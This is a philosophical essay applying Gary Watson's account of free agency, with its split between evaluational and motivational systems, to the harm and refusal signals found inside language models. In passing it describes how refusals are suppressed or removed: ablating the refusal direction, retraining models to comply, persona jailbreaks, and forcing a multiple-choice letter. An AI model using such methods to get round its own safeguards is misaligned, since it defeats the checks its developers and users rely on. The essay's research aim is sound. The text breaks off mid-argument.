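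## What did Gary Watson mean by an evaluational and a motivational system?

A model that answers a request despite a high harm reading resembles, at least from the outside, a person who acts against their own judgment. *Free Agency* is about such people. Watson began with the familiar view that people are free to the extent that they can do or get what they want. He thought this view was right but saw that it is hard to apply to people like kleptomaniacs, who feel compelled to steal.

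A kleptomaniac who takes a scarf from a shop wants to take it and does so intentionally. Anyone who does something intentionally must have been able to do it, so the familiar view seems to imply that every intentional action is free. Yet we often think that people who act from addictions, manias or phobias are not in control of what they do.

Critics had used such cases against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do (determinism). Compatibilists usually defined freedom as the ability to do what one wants. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin asked what grounds they would have, if determinism were true, for holding ordinary people responsible but not kleptomaniacs. Watson wanted to show that this familiar view of freedom can make room for unfree actions, though he did not set out to defend compatibilism. He proposed that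 in an unfree action people fail to get what they most want, and that their own will is the obstacle.

### Two senses of "most wants"

This sounds contradictory. If the kleptomaniac most wanted to leave the scarf alone, why did he take it? If we measure a desire's strength by whether the person acts on it, then people act on their strongest desire by definition, and its strength can't explain why they acted.

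Watson answers that "what one most wants" can mean either what a person desires most strongly or what the person values most. The kleptomaniac gets what he most wants in the first sense but not the second.

Two of Watson's examples involve desires for things that the person doesn't value at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees no good in drowning the child, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

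Such desires can be long-lasting. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has value but that a celibate life would be more fulfilling. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and gives them no weight. The first man gives up something he values, while the second does not, however strong his desire is.

Watson admits that cases like the second man's may be rare, since most people would see at least some good in the pleasure. More often, people value what they desire, but not in proportion to how strongly they desire it. Someone might see a little value in another drink and a lot in being able to drive home, and still want the drink more.

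### Plato against Hume

Valuing and desiring could not conflict in this way if all motivation came from the same source. Watson therefore sides with Plato against David Hume. Hume thought that reason discovers what is true and works out how to satisfy a person's existing desires, but supplies no motivation of its own. Plato thought that the rational part of the soul judges what is good, and that to judge something good is to want it.

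Watson illustrates the difference with decision theory, which scores an action by the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

expected desirability = sum of (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

Suppose the squash player can play on or concede. If he plays on, he has a 10% chance of winning, which he values at 10, and a 90% chance of losing with dignity, which he values at 2. He values conceding at 1. Playing on has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so he should play on. On Hume's picture, reason does this arithmetic with whatever values the player already has, while on Plato's it also determines the 10, the 2 and the 1.

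The player's urge to hit his opponent doesn't enter the calculation, although it may still move his arm. Watson concludes that wanting to do something does not, by itself, give a person a reason to do it. An unsatisfied desire can be distracting or painful, which is a reason to get rid of it, but a cold shower might do that as well as giving in would.

Watson borrows only the part of Plato's theory of the soul that he needs, which is the claim that people have independent sources of motivation, one of which is their judgment of what is good.

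### The source of a desire, not its content

According to Watson, whether a desire reflects a person's values depends on why they have it and what role it plays among their other desires and aims. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, because they want to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant, and a single desire to eat may have all of these sources at once. Watson therefore rejects sorting desires by what is desired, so that wanting to help a friend counts as a value and wanting to eat as an appetite.

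Two dinner guests might both turn down a second glass of wine, one because she judges that she shouldn't drink before driving and the other because the smell makes him feel sick. Both want to avoid the wine, but only her refusal comes from an evaluation. His aversion would persist even if he thought drinking the wine was the best thing to do.

Watson finds this independence from judgment in appetites such as hunger and in passions such as anger and fear. He says that an aversion rooted in upbringing can be equally independent of what a person now thinks, so a bodily origin is not essential.

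The sources can also depend on each other. Most people value eating partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and would think it a loss if tasteless capsules replaced food and took away their hunger. In this case the value depends on the appetite and doesn't conflict with it. Watson's distinction therefore implies only that reason and appetite can motivate a person to do different things, and he thinks that activities driven by appetite may be among the most worthwhile in life.

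### The two definitions

Watson finds it hard to define valuing by behaviour, because a person who values something, like a person who desires it, is disposed to try to get it. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment has to be cool because a strong desire can temporarily distort what someone calls good. Watson concedes that few people have a coherent plan for their lives, but he thinks most have long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

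Watson defines an agent's evaluational system, which he also calls the valuational system, as the set of considerations that combine with the agent's factual beliefs and probability estimates to produce judgments of the form "the thing for me to do in these circumstances ...", where a is an action. An agent's motivational system is "that set of considerations which move him to action".

Someone who finds a mushroom in the woods may believe that it is probably poisonous. This factual belief alone doesn't settle what to do. Combined with the value the person places on staying alive, it leads to the judgment that the thing to do is leave the mushroom where it is. The value belongs to the person's evaluational system, which produces such judgments when combined with factual beliefs. If the value also makes the person walk away, it belongs to the motivational system too.

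The two systems are in harmony to the extent that the considerations behind an agent's judgments also determine what the agent does. Unfree action is possible because this harmony may be incomplete. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal is largely independent of his evaluational system, and Watson thinks this is why we regard his thefts as unfree. Determinism is not the reason, since the thefts would seem just as unfree if the desires arose at random.

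The philosopher A. J. Ayer had offered a related explanation in an essay that Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Ayer thought that the kleptomaniac is unfree because he would steal even if he resolved not to. Watson explains more fully what goes wrong, because he describes a motive that operates independently of what the person values.

However, a conflict between values and motives isn't enough to show compulsion. A dieter who eats a slice of cake against his better judgment may only be weak-willed, in which case he could have left it alone. Watson acknowledges that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, and that he would need a further argument to show that unfree agents cannot do what they value.

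The absence of conflict between what a being values and what it desires is not enough to show that it is free. Watson ends with two kinds of being in which this conflict could never arise. God, as traditionally conceived, is completely free because his only source of motivation is his judgment of what is good. Non-human animals, on the usual view, also have a single source of motivation, but it is appetite and perhaps passion. They have no evaluational system for their desires to conflict with. Human beings are somewhere in between, and are free agents only in some respects.

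### Why the systems must overlap

The two systems can't be wholly separate, because to value something is in part to want it. Watson therefore treats being inclined to act, at least in suitable circumstances, as a test of whether a person values something. If someone claims to value his health but never feels any inclination to look after it, even when doing so would require no sacrifice, his claim is false.

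The test requires only some inclination to act on one's values, so a smoker who values his health may light a cigarette every day and still pass, provided he sometimes feels inclined to stop. Watson says the evaluational system must have a "considerable" grip on the motivational system, but he doesn't say how strong the grip has to be, and the smoker's inclination could be very weak.

Some judgments of value seem to fail the test altogether. A person may think a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile but have no wish to live that way. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, addresses this example by distinguishing judging something valuable from valuing it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he holds that a person values something only if they judge it valuable, respond to it emotionally, see reason to respond that way and have certain motivations concerning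 it.

Mitchell-Yellin thinks even the bare judgment motivates to some extent. A person who admires the meditator's life without wanting it may still be moved to respect it, for instance by objecting if a government tried to outlaw it. This is a weaker form of Watson's claim that evaluations necessarily motivate, because the motivation need not be to pursue the thing judged good.

### An agent cannot leave its whole standpoint

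Watson calls the evaluational system an agent's standpoint, the point of view from which the agent judges the world. A person can disown any particular craving, even one they act on every day, and they can disown particular values too. Someone who grew up wanting wealth above everything might come to think they lost friendships because of it, and stop valuing it. But they reject wealth because they value friendship, and they could question the value of friendship only by relying on something else they care about.

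According to Watson, to dissociate oneself from a value is to repudiate it, and a value that a person has sincerely repudiated is no longer part of their evaluational system. Someone who tried to repudiate all their values at once would have no standpoint left from which to do it and would lose their identity as an agent.

Watson identifies the agent more closely with the evaluational system than with the strongest desire. The standpoint this system provides can be incomplete or conflicted, since people have commitments they can't reconcile and questions they can't answer. In the extreme case, however, he is inclined to think that a person split between several standpoints has no standpoint at all.

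### How this differs from Frankfurt's second-order desires

Harry Frankfurt had addressed the same problem in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) by dividing desires into levels. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to lead to action. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants his desire to refrain to prevail, so when he takes the drug his will is not free. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. Watson objects that a second-order volition is only one more desire. Having one doesn't explain why it represents the addict better than his craving does, since he might be as indifferent to it as a wanton is to its first-order desires. Frankfurt answered that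 a person can commit decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question about higher orders, but Watson finds this arbitrary. (Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning an absence of resistance to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.) Watson thinks people usually start by asking which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. If the addict judges that he should refrain, he will also want his desire to refrain to be effective, so the second-order volition gets its special status from his evaluation.

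### Piper's objection

Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, agrees that Frankfurt's stopping point is arbitrary, but argues that Watson's is no better. Watson stops at the values that define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, but calling a value defensible doesn't make it so. Piper imagines a person who loves to howl at the moon and counts this as part of such a life. We can ask what justifies that value, and then what justifies the answer. Unless Watson can say what makes a value defensible, he has only moved the regress from desires to values.

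Piper also complains that Watson doesn't explain why values have more authority than desires. He assumes that people identify with their values and regard conflicting desires as alien. She thinks that actions express the self, so the source that produces an action represents the agent at that moment, even if it is a desire the agent rationally condemns. If reason and desire were equally strong, the agent might be unable to act at all, like Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical piles of hay. If people have two sources of motivation and nothing to decide between them, it is hard to see how they ever act decisively.

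The best reply to the charge of regress uses Watson's point that an agent cannot leave its whole standpoint. Mitchell-Yellin develops the idea with Neurath's boat, whose sailors must repair it at sea and can replace any plank only while standing on the others. A person can question any value, but only by relying on values that are not in question at the time. Piper's howler might ask whether howling is worth the sleep it costs him, and on another occasion ask why he cares so much about sleep. He can answer both questions without a higher-order value, so there is no regress. Mitchell-Yellin also defended Watson against a similar charge by the philosopher Sarah Buss in an earlier paper, *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014).

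Neurath's boat explains how people can criticise their values, but not why the values they end up with are good ones. A howler whose values all supported one another could examine each in turn and go on howling. Piper wants criteria that would give the howler a reason to value something else. Neurath's boat doesn't supply any, so her objection still stands against Watson's theory of justification.

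It is less of a problem for his account of unfree action. To explain why a theft is unfree, Watson needs to know what the thief values, not whether the thief is right to value it. Someone with foolish values can act against them, just as the kleptomaniac acts against his own values.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), agents have to treat their own judgments about how to act as authoritative, because a judgment whose authority they rejected would no longer be their own conclusion about what to do. If this is right, the all-things-considered judgment is the agent's answer about which course to take, reached after considering the desire, and not just another force competing with it. The entry adds that authority doesn't guarantee control, much as a political leader can hold office without real power, and this describes the kleptomaniac fairly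 well.

Piper could object that this reply identifies the agent with the one who judges, when she had asked why the agent shouldn't be the one who acts. So the reply makes Watson's assumption more plausible but doesn't quite prove it.

Piper's further objection, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, is that Watson concentrates on which action is worth doing and so neglects self-reflection. She argues that one reason for choosing an action is that the kind of person we hope to be would choose it. This objection seems easier to answer, because becoming a certain kind of person can be one of the ends in someone's evaluational system. Watson also accepts that people form desires about their own desires, and denies only that those desires are fundamental.

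A harder problem for Watson is where people's values come from. Indoctrination could give people values and motives that match perfectly, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, but they would hardly be free. Watson acknowledged in 1982 that this problem affects his account as well as Frankfurt's, and suggested that freedom also requires the ability to reflect critically on one's values and change them.

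### The argument to be tested

Watson was writing about people, and he did not propose a test for finding his two systems in anything else. But his distinction suggests an argument about the language models in the experiments:

1. The harm signal and the refusal signal are separable.
2. The harm signal is an evaluation.
3. The refusal signal is a motive.
4. If an agent's evaluation and motive are separable, the agent has an evaluational system and a motivational system in Watson's sense.

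Therefore, these models have an evaluational system and a motivational system in Watson's sense.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true and the models count as agents, which the fourth premise assumes. The experiments support the first premise, provided that "separable" doesn't mean "independent". Refusal still depends to some extent on the harm signal, but this is not in itself an objection. Watson's two systems also have to overlap, and a signal that never inclined a model to do anything could not be one of its values. The second and third premises are harder to establish by experiment alone, because they also depend on what Watson requires for something to count as an evaluation or a motive.

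## Is the harm signal an evaluation in Watson's sense?

Suppose someone asks a chat model why they should never mix bleach with ammonia. The answer is that the mixture gives off chloramine, a gas that damages the lungs. Most people who ask are cleaning a bathroom or deciding what to keep under the sink, but the answer would also be of some use to a poisoner. Specialists in weapons control call such knowledge dual-use.

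Someone deciding whether to answer could reach any of these conclusions:

- The answer could help someone cause harm.
- That risk counts against answering.
- All things considered, the thing to do is answer.

A poisoner would agree that the answer could help someone cause harm, but wouldn't see that as a reason to withhold it. A chemistry teacher would see the risk as a reason to withhold the answer, but would give it anyway because far more people need the warning than would misuse it.

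In Watson's terms, the teacher's concern about the risk belongs to her evaluational system, and her decision that she should answer is the kind of judgment this system produces. The belief that the answer could help someone cause harm, which she shares with the poisoner, looks like one of the factual beliefs the system uses.

A belief about harm can be a long way from a decision. Let refusing have a value of 0. Suppose an honest person gains 1 from the answer, one person in 10,000 who asks is a poisoner, and the answer does 1,000 worth of damage in the poisoner's hands. The expected value of answering is

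0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) ≈ 0.9

so the thing to do is answer. If the question were how to make a nerve agent, the damage might be 1,000,000, which brings the total to about −99, so the thing to do is refuse. Yet "Could this cause harm?" has the same correct answer, yes, for both questions.

### Which conclusion does the harm signal track?

The harmful requests that researchers use to find a harmfulness direction ask for things like malware or help with fraud, and there is usually little reason to answer them. For these requests, believing that the answer could cause harm, objecting to helping and deciding to refuse all occur together, so the direction could track any of the three. People may even have labeled the requests "harmful" because they thought a model should refuse them, in which case the label already includes part of the decision.

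Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task narrows this down a little, because it connects the direction with the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. But the task didn't ask whether helping would be wrong or what the model should do. It also described the user in the third person, while Watson's evaluational system yields judgments about what *I* should do.

A system can classify harm without making a practical judgment. Llama Guard, for example, labels text as safe or unsafe, and whoever built the surrounding software decides what happens next. A chat model's harm signal could work like a built-in Llama Guard, with other parts of the network determining the response.

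### Harm as a matter of fact, or of other people's standards

On the most deflationary reading, the harm signal is a prediction. It draws on facts about chemistry, such as that chloramine damages lungs, and facts about people, such as how likely a reader is to misuse it. Hume's Reason could supply both, and Watson describes that faculty as "completely dumb on the question of what to do". A poisoner choosing between two chemicals needs an accurate estimate of harm at least as much as the teacher does. If he could read the model's harm signal, he could use it to pick the more dangerous chemical. The same information would lead the teacher to lock that chemical away, because she and the poisoner value different things.

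The signal could also represent what people call harmful. The philosopher R. M. Hare described moral judgments made in an "inverted commas" sense, in which the speaker only reports a standard that others hold. A visitor who has learned the local customs might say that wearing shoes indoors is wrong, meaning only that people there disapprove of it. Language models learn from much text in which people condemn things, and often from examples that people have labelled harmful. They could learn to predict very well which label people would use without having any standard of their own.

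Even a person's evaluative language doesn't settle what they value. Watson imagines someone brought up to believe that divorce is always to be avoided. This person still says that divorce is wicked and feels guilty about it, but no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson thinks this person doesn't value staying married, whatever words they use. A model's statement that a request is harmful and wrong is even weaker evidence of what it values, since developers train models to talk that way.

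### Why the signal might be an evaluation after all

Harm is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that is both descriptive and evaluative. A chemist can describe what chloramine does to lung tissue without using the word "harm", but calling the result harm adds that it is bad for the person. If the signal represents harm itself, and not just things like toxic gases and forged documents, it seems to represent something evaluative.

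But someone can judge that an act is bad for another person without taking that as a reason not to do it. The poisoner understands that chloramine is bad for his victim, which is why he wants it. The thickness of the concept of harm therefore shows that a harm signal may have evaluative content, but not that the model counts harm against helping.

A better argument is that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so in these models, unlike in the poisoner, a higher harm reading works against helping. According to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whom Watson cites as an opponent, anything that someone takes an interest in, by seeking or avoiding it, thereby has value. If we applied Perry's view to models, a signal that made a model avoid certain requests might be enough for valuing.

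Watson rejects this view because it makes every craving a value. On his account, influence on action can't distinguish a value from a desire or a factual belief. The belief that a mushroom is poisonous affects what people do only because they value staying alive. Similarly, the harm signal could be a belief that leads to refusal because of something else in the model, such as the connection from high harm readings to refusal.

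That connection might then be the better candidate for an evaluation, since it determines how much harm the model tolerates before refusing. But it doesn't behave much like a weighing of harm. Rodríguez and colleagues found that all eight models refused less at the same harm reading when they had tools, although a model that can send the fraudulent email would seem to have more reason to refuse than one that can only describe it. The result isn't decisive, because a tool may also be more useful to an honest user. But since every model shifted the same way, it looks more like habits learned in conversation failing to carry over than a considered trade-off.

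### Must a value judgment motivate?

When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to comply with harmful requests, the harm signal remained. The retrained models might still judge that helping is wrong, if value judgments can exist without motivation. But if a value judgment always motivates, a signal that had lost all influence on the model's behaviour couldn't be one.

In *Free Agency*, Watson treated some inclination to act as a test of whether a person values something. In a later essay, *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he criticised his earlier account for treating valuing something as the same as judging it good. He now thought that people can judge something valuable without valuing it, because the judgment doesn't necessarily motivate them. He also thought that they can embrace something without judging it best. They may find it thrilling and do it without regret, though they wouldn't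 defend it as part of a good life.

This change divides the second premise into two claims. The first is that the harm signal is a judgment that helping would be bad. The second, stronger claim is that the model values avoiding harm. On Watson's view after 1987, evidence for the first is no longer automatically evidence for the second.

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgments must motivate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains the strong form as the claim that anyone who makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it, even if something else, such as self-interest, outweighs it. On this view, a person who judges that she ought to help a friend move house, but invents an excuse, must have had some motivation to help.

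*Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies, 2003) argues that some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. Researchers call their condition "acquired sociopathy". According to Roskies, these people have normal moral beliefs and make normal moral judgments but are not inclined to act on them. She argues that internalists must either weaken their thesis until it is no longer interesting or keep a substantial version that these patients show to be false.

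The philosopher Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not have moral beliefs. Someone can reason that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, countered that someone with only such conditional beliefs couldn't answer the plain question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" The patients do answer such questions, and they give the same answers as other people.

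Cholbi also argued that the patients' behaviour is evidence that they lack the beliefs, since a person who believes something acts in ways characteristic of believing it. Roskies objects that this argument is circular if it assumes that everyone with a moral belief must be motivated by it, because that is internalism. If it assumes only that most people with the belief are motivated, the patients may be exceptions, and their behaviour doesn't support internalism.

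His remaining argument was that the patients are bad at reading other people's minds, so we shouldn't trust their reports about their own. But they failed a test of recognising a faux pas, which requires some grasp of other people's feelings as well as their beliefs. They passed the standard tests of understanding that another person can believe something false.

Roskies explains the patients by a lost connection between moral thinking and motivation. On her model, people need the damaged region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Damage early in life prevents people from learning the concepts, while damage in adulthood leaves the concepts intact but disconnects them from the systems for emotion and motivation. She compares this to damage to the hippocampus, after which people struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. If she is right, moral beliefs normally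 motivate us through connections in the brain that can be damaged.

### Do the patients make Watson's kind of judgment?

One of several replies to Roskies, which she attributes to Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, is that the patients are in fact motivated. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe abnormal skin-conductance responses in such patients and poor performance on a gambling task that simulates real-life decisions. But skin conductance measures bodily arousal, and a person might have a weak motive without any measurable arousal. Doing badly at a gambling task also doesn't show that someone is indifferent to right and wrong.

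Greene and Haidt also report that the patients keep their abstract social knowledge "in spite of their disastrous real-life judgment". This suggests an objection that matters more for Watson. The patients may know the general answers and still not judge that they should keep this promise or turn down this bad investment. Watson's evaluations are judgments about particular circumstances. If the patients don't make those judgments, they are evidence that general moral beliefs can exist without motivation, but not that Watson's all-things-considered judgments can.

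Internalists can also retreat to a weaker principle. According to a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, R. Jay Wallace holds that recognising a reason motivates people insofar as they are rational. On this view, a patient who judges that he ought to keep a promise but feels no inclination to do so is irrational, so he is not a counterexample. The principle implies that something has gone wrong with the patient, which a mere statistical link between judgment and motivation would not imply. It therefore has content, though Roskies might still call it the uninteresting horn of her dilemma.

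Roskies's account seems to fit the retrained models well. If moral judgments can lose their power to motivate, these models could still judge helping to be wrong even though they comply.

However, the comparison assumes that the models made such a judgment. Roskies can point to the ordinary moral beliefs the patients held before their injuries, and nothing known about the injuries suggests that they would erase those beliefs. Both she and Cholbi set aside the inverted-commas explanation, on which the patients only report other people's standards. That explanation is much harder to dismiss for a language model, which has no such history of moral belief and learned from other people's statements about right and wrong, even though it can answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" as most people would. The patients therefore help to show that an evaluation without motivation is possible, but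 they don't make it more likely that the harm signal is one.

The weaker principle doesn't help identify an evaluation either. Calling a retrained model irrational for complying assumes that the model judged it should refuse, which is the point in question.

### Knowing that something is bad and feeling that it is bad

Perhaps the harm signal is something like an unpleasant feeling about a request. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams assessed experiments said to show that language models have states with the functional role of pleasure and displeasure, whether or not the models are conscious. He uses the term "valence" for this dimension of pleasantness and unpleasantness.

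Williams borrows a distinction from the psychologists Oksana Itkes and Assaf Kron. Semantic valence is stored knowledge or belief about how good or bad something is, while affective valence is a pleasant or unpleasant response that occurs at a particular time. Someone can know that a distant earthquake was terrible and feel nothing while reading about it. They can also believe that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling anything.

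An experiment by Anthropic researchers shows how hard it is to tell the two apart in a model. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved along an axis that correlates with how people rate the pleasantness of emotions. Only the number changed, so alarming vocabulary can't explain the shift. But the model used the same representations for the emotions of its own character, the user and people in stories. Williams therefore suggests that these representations may be closer to beliefs about how someone feels, and that any valence they encode is semantic.

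In another experiment, where models could end a conversation, Ren and colleagues found that models tended to leave the conversations they rated as making them less happy, though the strength of this link varied a lot between models. Williams points out that a model might have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could explain both the low ratings and the early exits. The apparent displeasure at a harmful request could then be a dispassionate classification of it.

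Even a causal effect on refusal is weak evidence about what a signal represents. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to move through a text maze in which some tiles earned reward and others lost it. From its activations they extracted a direction for ending on a losing tile. Adding this direction made the model refuse more requests, and it did the same in a model that had not been trained on the maze. They interpret the direction as an estimate of how badly things are going for the model. If they are right, a signal can promote refusal without representing harm to anyone else.

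Whether an affective harm signal would support the second premise depends partly on what valence is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) contrasts the theory that negative valence is a command to have less of the present experience with the theory he defends, that it is a non-conceptual representation of something as bad. An affective harm signal would belong with Watson's motives on the first theory and would be closer to an evaluation on the second, though it still wouldn't be a judgment about what to do.

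Carruthers describes how feelings can contribute to such a judgment in people. We imagine the alternatives, respond to each with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and generally choose the one that feels best, unless it conflicts with an existing goal. Beliefs also affect feelings, so expecting a wine to taste good makes it taste better. Semantic and affective valence, though distinct, can therefore influence each other.

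Watson looks for a person's values in what they would say in a cool moment, and he doesn't require evaluations to be felt. He also allows that someone may feel guilt or disgust about things they don't think wrong. A model without feelings could therefore still have evaluations in his sense, and showing that the harm signal is affective wouldn't show that it is an evaluation. Semantic valence is closer to what Watson has in mind, but it isn't sufficient either, since the poisoner knows a great deal about what is bad for people.

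### Tests that could tell the difference

Watson says a being that makes all-things-considered judgments must assign values to alternative states of affairs and rank them by worth. This suggests experiments that go beyond sorting plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones.

An experimenter could vary the benefit of an answer while keeping its danger the same. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks about chloramine because one patient needs treatment or, in another version, because fifty do. The risk that the pharmacist misuses the answer is the same in both versions, so a factual estimate of harm should not change. An overall judgment about whether to answer should move towards answering when there are more patients. If the harm signal fell as the number of patients rose, it would seem to include some of that overall judgment. If it stayed level while the model became more willing to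 answer, it would be an input to a decision made elsewhere.

The signal might still be an evaluative consideration in the second case, since Watson's system includes considerations as well as the judgments they produce. To test this, the experimenter would also vary the danger. If the model weighs harm against benefit, the number of patients needed to get an answer should rise with the danger of the question. If the model instead refuses whenever the harm signal passes a fixed level, the number of patients should make no difference. The experimenter would also have to change the harm signal directly, to check that the trade-off depends on it and not on some other response to the wording.

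Testing for a ranking requires a different set-up, because the harmfulness direction gives one reading for each request, not one for each possible reply. Sometimes refusing is the most harmful option. If a person has already mixed the chemicals and is coughing, the model could give first aid advice, refuse to discuss toxic gases, or explain how to produce more gas. An evaluation should rank first aid highest. The experimenter could describe each reply in a separate prompt and test whether the harm readings predict the model's choice. Steering the reading for one reply should then change the choice.

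In similar work described by Williams, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers each task. Steering along it could make Gemma 3 27B choose a task it otherwise would not have chosen, but had no such effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. Removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism behind them. The experiment shows that a model can have an internal scale that influences its choices, but preferring one task to another need not reflect a judgment about which is more worth doing.

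Another experiment could change the standard of harm by stipulating in the prompt that, for this exercise, a request counts as harmful only if it could damage a building. By that standard, the question about bleach is harmless. If the harm signal fell for that question, it would seem to track whatever standard was in force, much as the visitor tracks local customs about shoes. The inversion task didn't test this, because it changed which word the model should use for "harmful" but not the standard of harm. The persona jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied come a little closer to testing it. The harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B stayed active while the model played a character, but playing a character doesn't necessarily change what counts as harm.

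A signal unaffected by the stipulation wouldn't necessarily be an evaluation, because a factual belief that chloramine damages lungs should be unaffected too. The result would be stronger evidence if the same signal also passed the other tests. A person with a settled objection to poisoning can apply the building rule correctly, answer "harmless", and still refuse to help a poisoner. The closest equivalent in a model would be a reply that followed the building rule while the harm signal stayed high and continued to count against helping, in proportion to the danger and the benefit.

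## Is the refusal signal a motive?

A shop assistant who wants to go home has a motive for turning away a late customer with "I'm sorry, we're closed." A recording that plays the same message to callers also turns people away, but it has no motive.

In a footnote, Watson says that he will call "virtually any motivational factor" a want if it can help explain intentional action. The assistant's tiredness qualifies, as would spite or loyalty to the manager. The timer that starts the recording doesn't, because the recording does nothing intentionally. The refusal signal helps explain why models refuse, since adding it produces refusals and removing it usually stops them. But it is a want only if refusing is an intentional action.

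### Do models refuse intentionally?

Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind would settle this by looking at behaviour. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains, they hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. The first difficulty *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises for applying this view to language models is identifying what actions they can perform. A chat model without tools can only write. But people also refuse by saying so, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) notes that interpretationists count verbal behaviour as action.

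A more serious worry is that the test is too easy to pass, since we could also describe a thermometer as wanting to report the temperature. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Daniel Dennett answers that such a description counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The rival explanation of refusal is that training made "I cannot" a likely opening after certain kinds of prompt, so a motive has to explain something that this doesn't.

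Robert Stalnaker's account of desire suggests what that could be. On his view, someone who desires an outcome is inclined to act in ways that would help bring it about if their beliefs were true. The shop assistant points at the sign if he believes the customer is deaf, and bolts the door if he believes it is unlocked. His actions change with his beliefs because they all serve one end, whereas the recording plays the same message whatever the caller does.

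Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to a simulated character run by a language model. The character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of its town and used their suggestions in the plans. Without the goal, little would connect its conversations with them.

Accounts like Stalnaker's require no particular internal structure and no consciousness, so they don't rule out desires in a chat model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, argue for desires in language agents, which are programs that store goals, plans and memories as text for a language model to consult. In a language agent, the desire is a sentence in a file, which the model combines with other sentences about what is true. A refusal direction has no such sentence. In the published version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Jerry Fodor's requirement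 that a mental representation have causal powers and affect behaviour in the ways ordinary psychology would lead us to expect. Steering experiments show that the refusal direction has causal powers, but not that it works together with a model's beliefs to select a means to an end.

Some philosophers think desire requires more than a disposition to act. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that rote habits and compulsions both lack this attraction. They also mention Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, whether or not anything about a playing radio appeals to him.

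Watson's inclusive sense of "want" would probably cover the man with the radios, because he turns them on intentionally. He would presumably also plug in a radio that had come unplugged. If his hand merely jerked through the same arc whenever he saw a radio, he wouldn't be acting on a want. So a motive in Watson's sense requires some flexibility about means, though it doesn't have to involve attraction.

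### A desire, a decision or a habit

Suppose a stranger asks a locksmith to open a neighbour's front door, and the locksmith says, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." He might say it because he wants no part in a burglary. He might be announcing a decision he has already made. Or he might say it automatically whenever someone mentions a neighbour's door. The refusal signal could likewise be a motive, an announcement of a decision already made, or an automatic reaction.

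| Reading | What should happen if the usual refusal is unavailable |
|---|---|
| A desire not to help | The model avoids helping by other means, such as a vague answer, a wrong answer or leaving the conversation |
| A decision already made | The model carries out the decision in another form, or has to decide again |
| A habit of producing certain words | The refusal disappears and the model helps |

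Multiple-choice questions come close to the required test. A locksmith who had to pick one of four answers about how to open a lock could pick a wrong one to keep a burglar out. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost always chose a letter, even for hazardous questions that they often refused in open form. They were also about as accurate on the questions they refused as on the ones they never refused. If they had a desire not to help, it didn't lead them to give wrong answers.

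This fits the habit reading best, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who objects to explaining how to make a weapon may see no harm in choosing a letter on a multiple-choice exam, because a letter reveals much less than an explanation. A desire to refuse might also be too weak to overcome the instruction to answer with a letter. That instruction suppressed the refusals whether it came in the system prompt or from the user.

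A model that can leave a conversation has another way of not helping. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways for models to leave: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase with the same effect, and a question asking whether the model wants to leave. In versions of Qwen3 8B with the refusal direction removed, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. The model seems to have left because it could not refuse.

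Their way of estimating the rate offers a duller explanation. For the tool and the phrase, they measured refusing and leaving separately and multiplied:

rate of leaving without refusing ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × leaving rate

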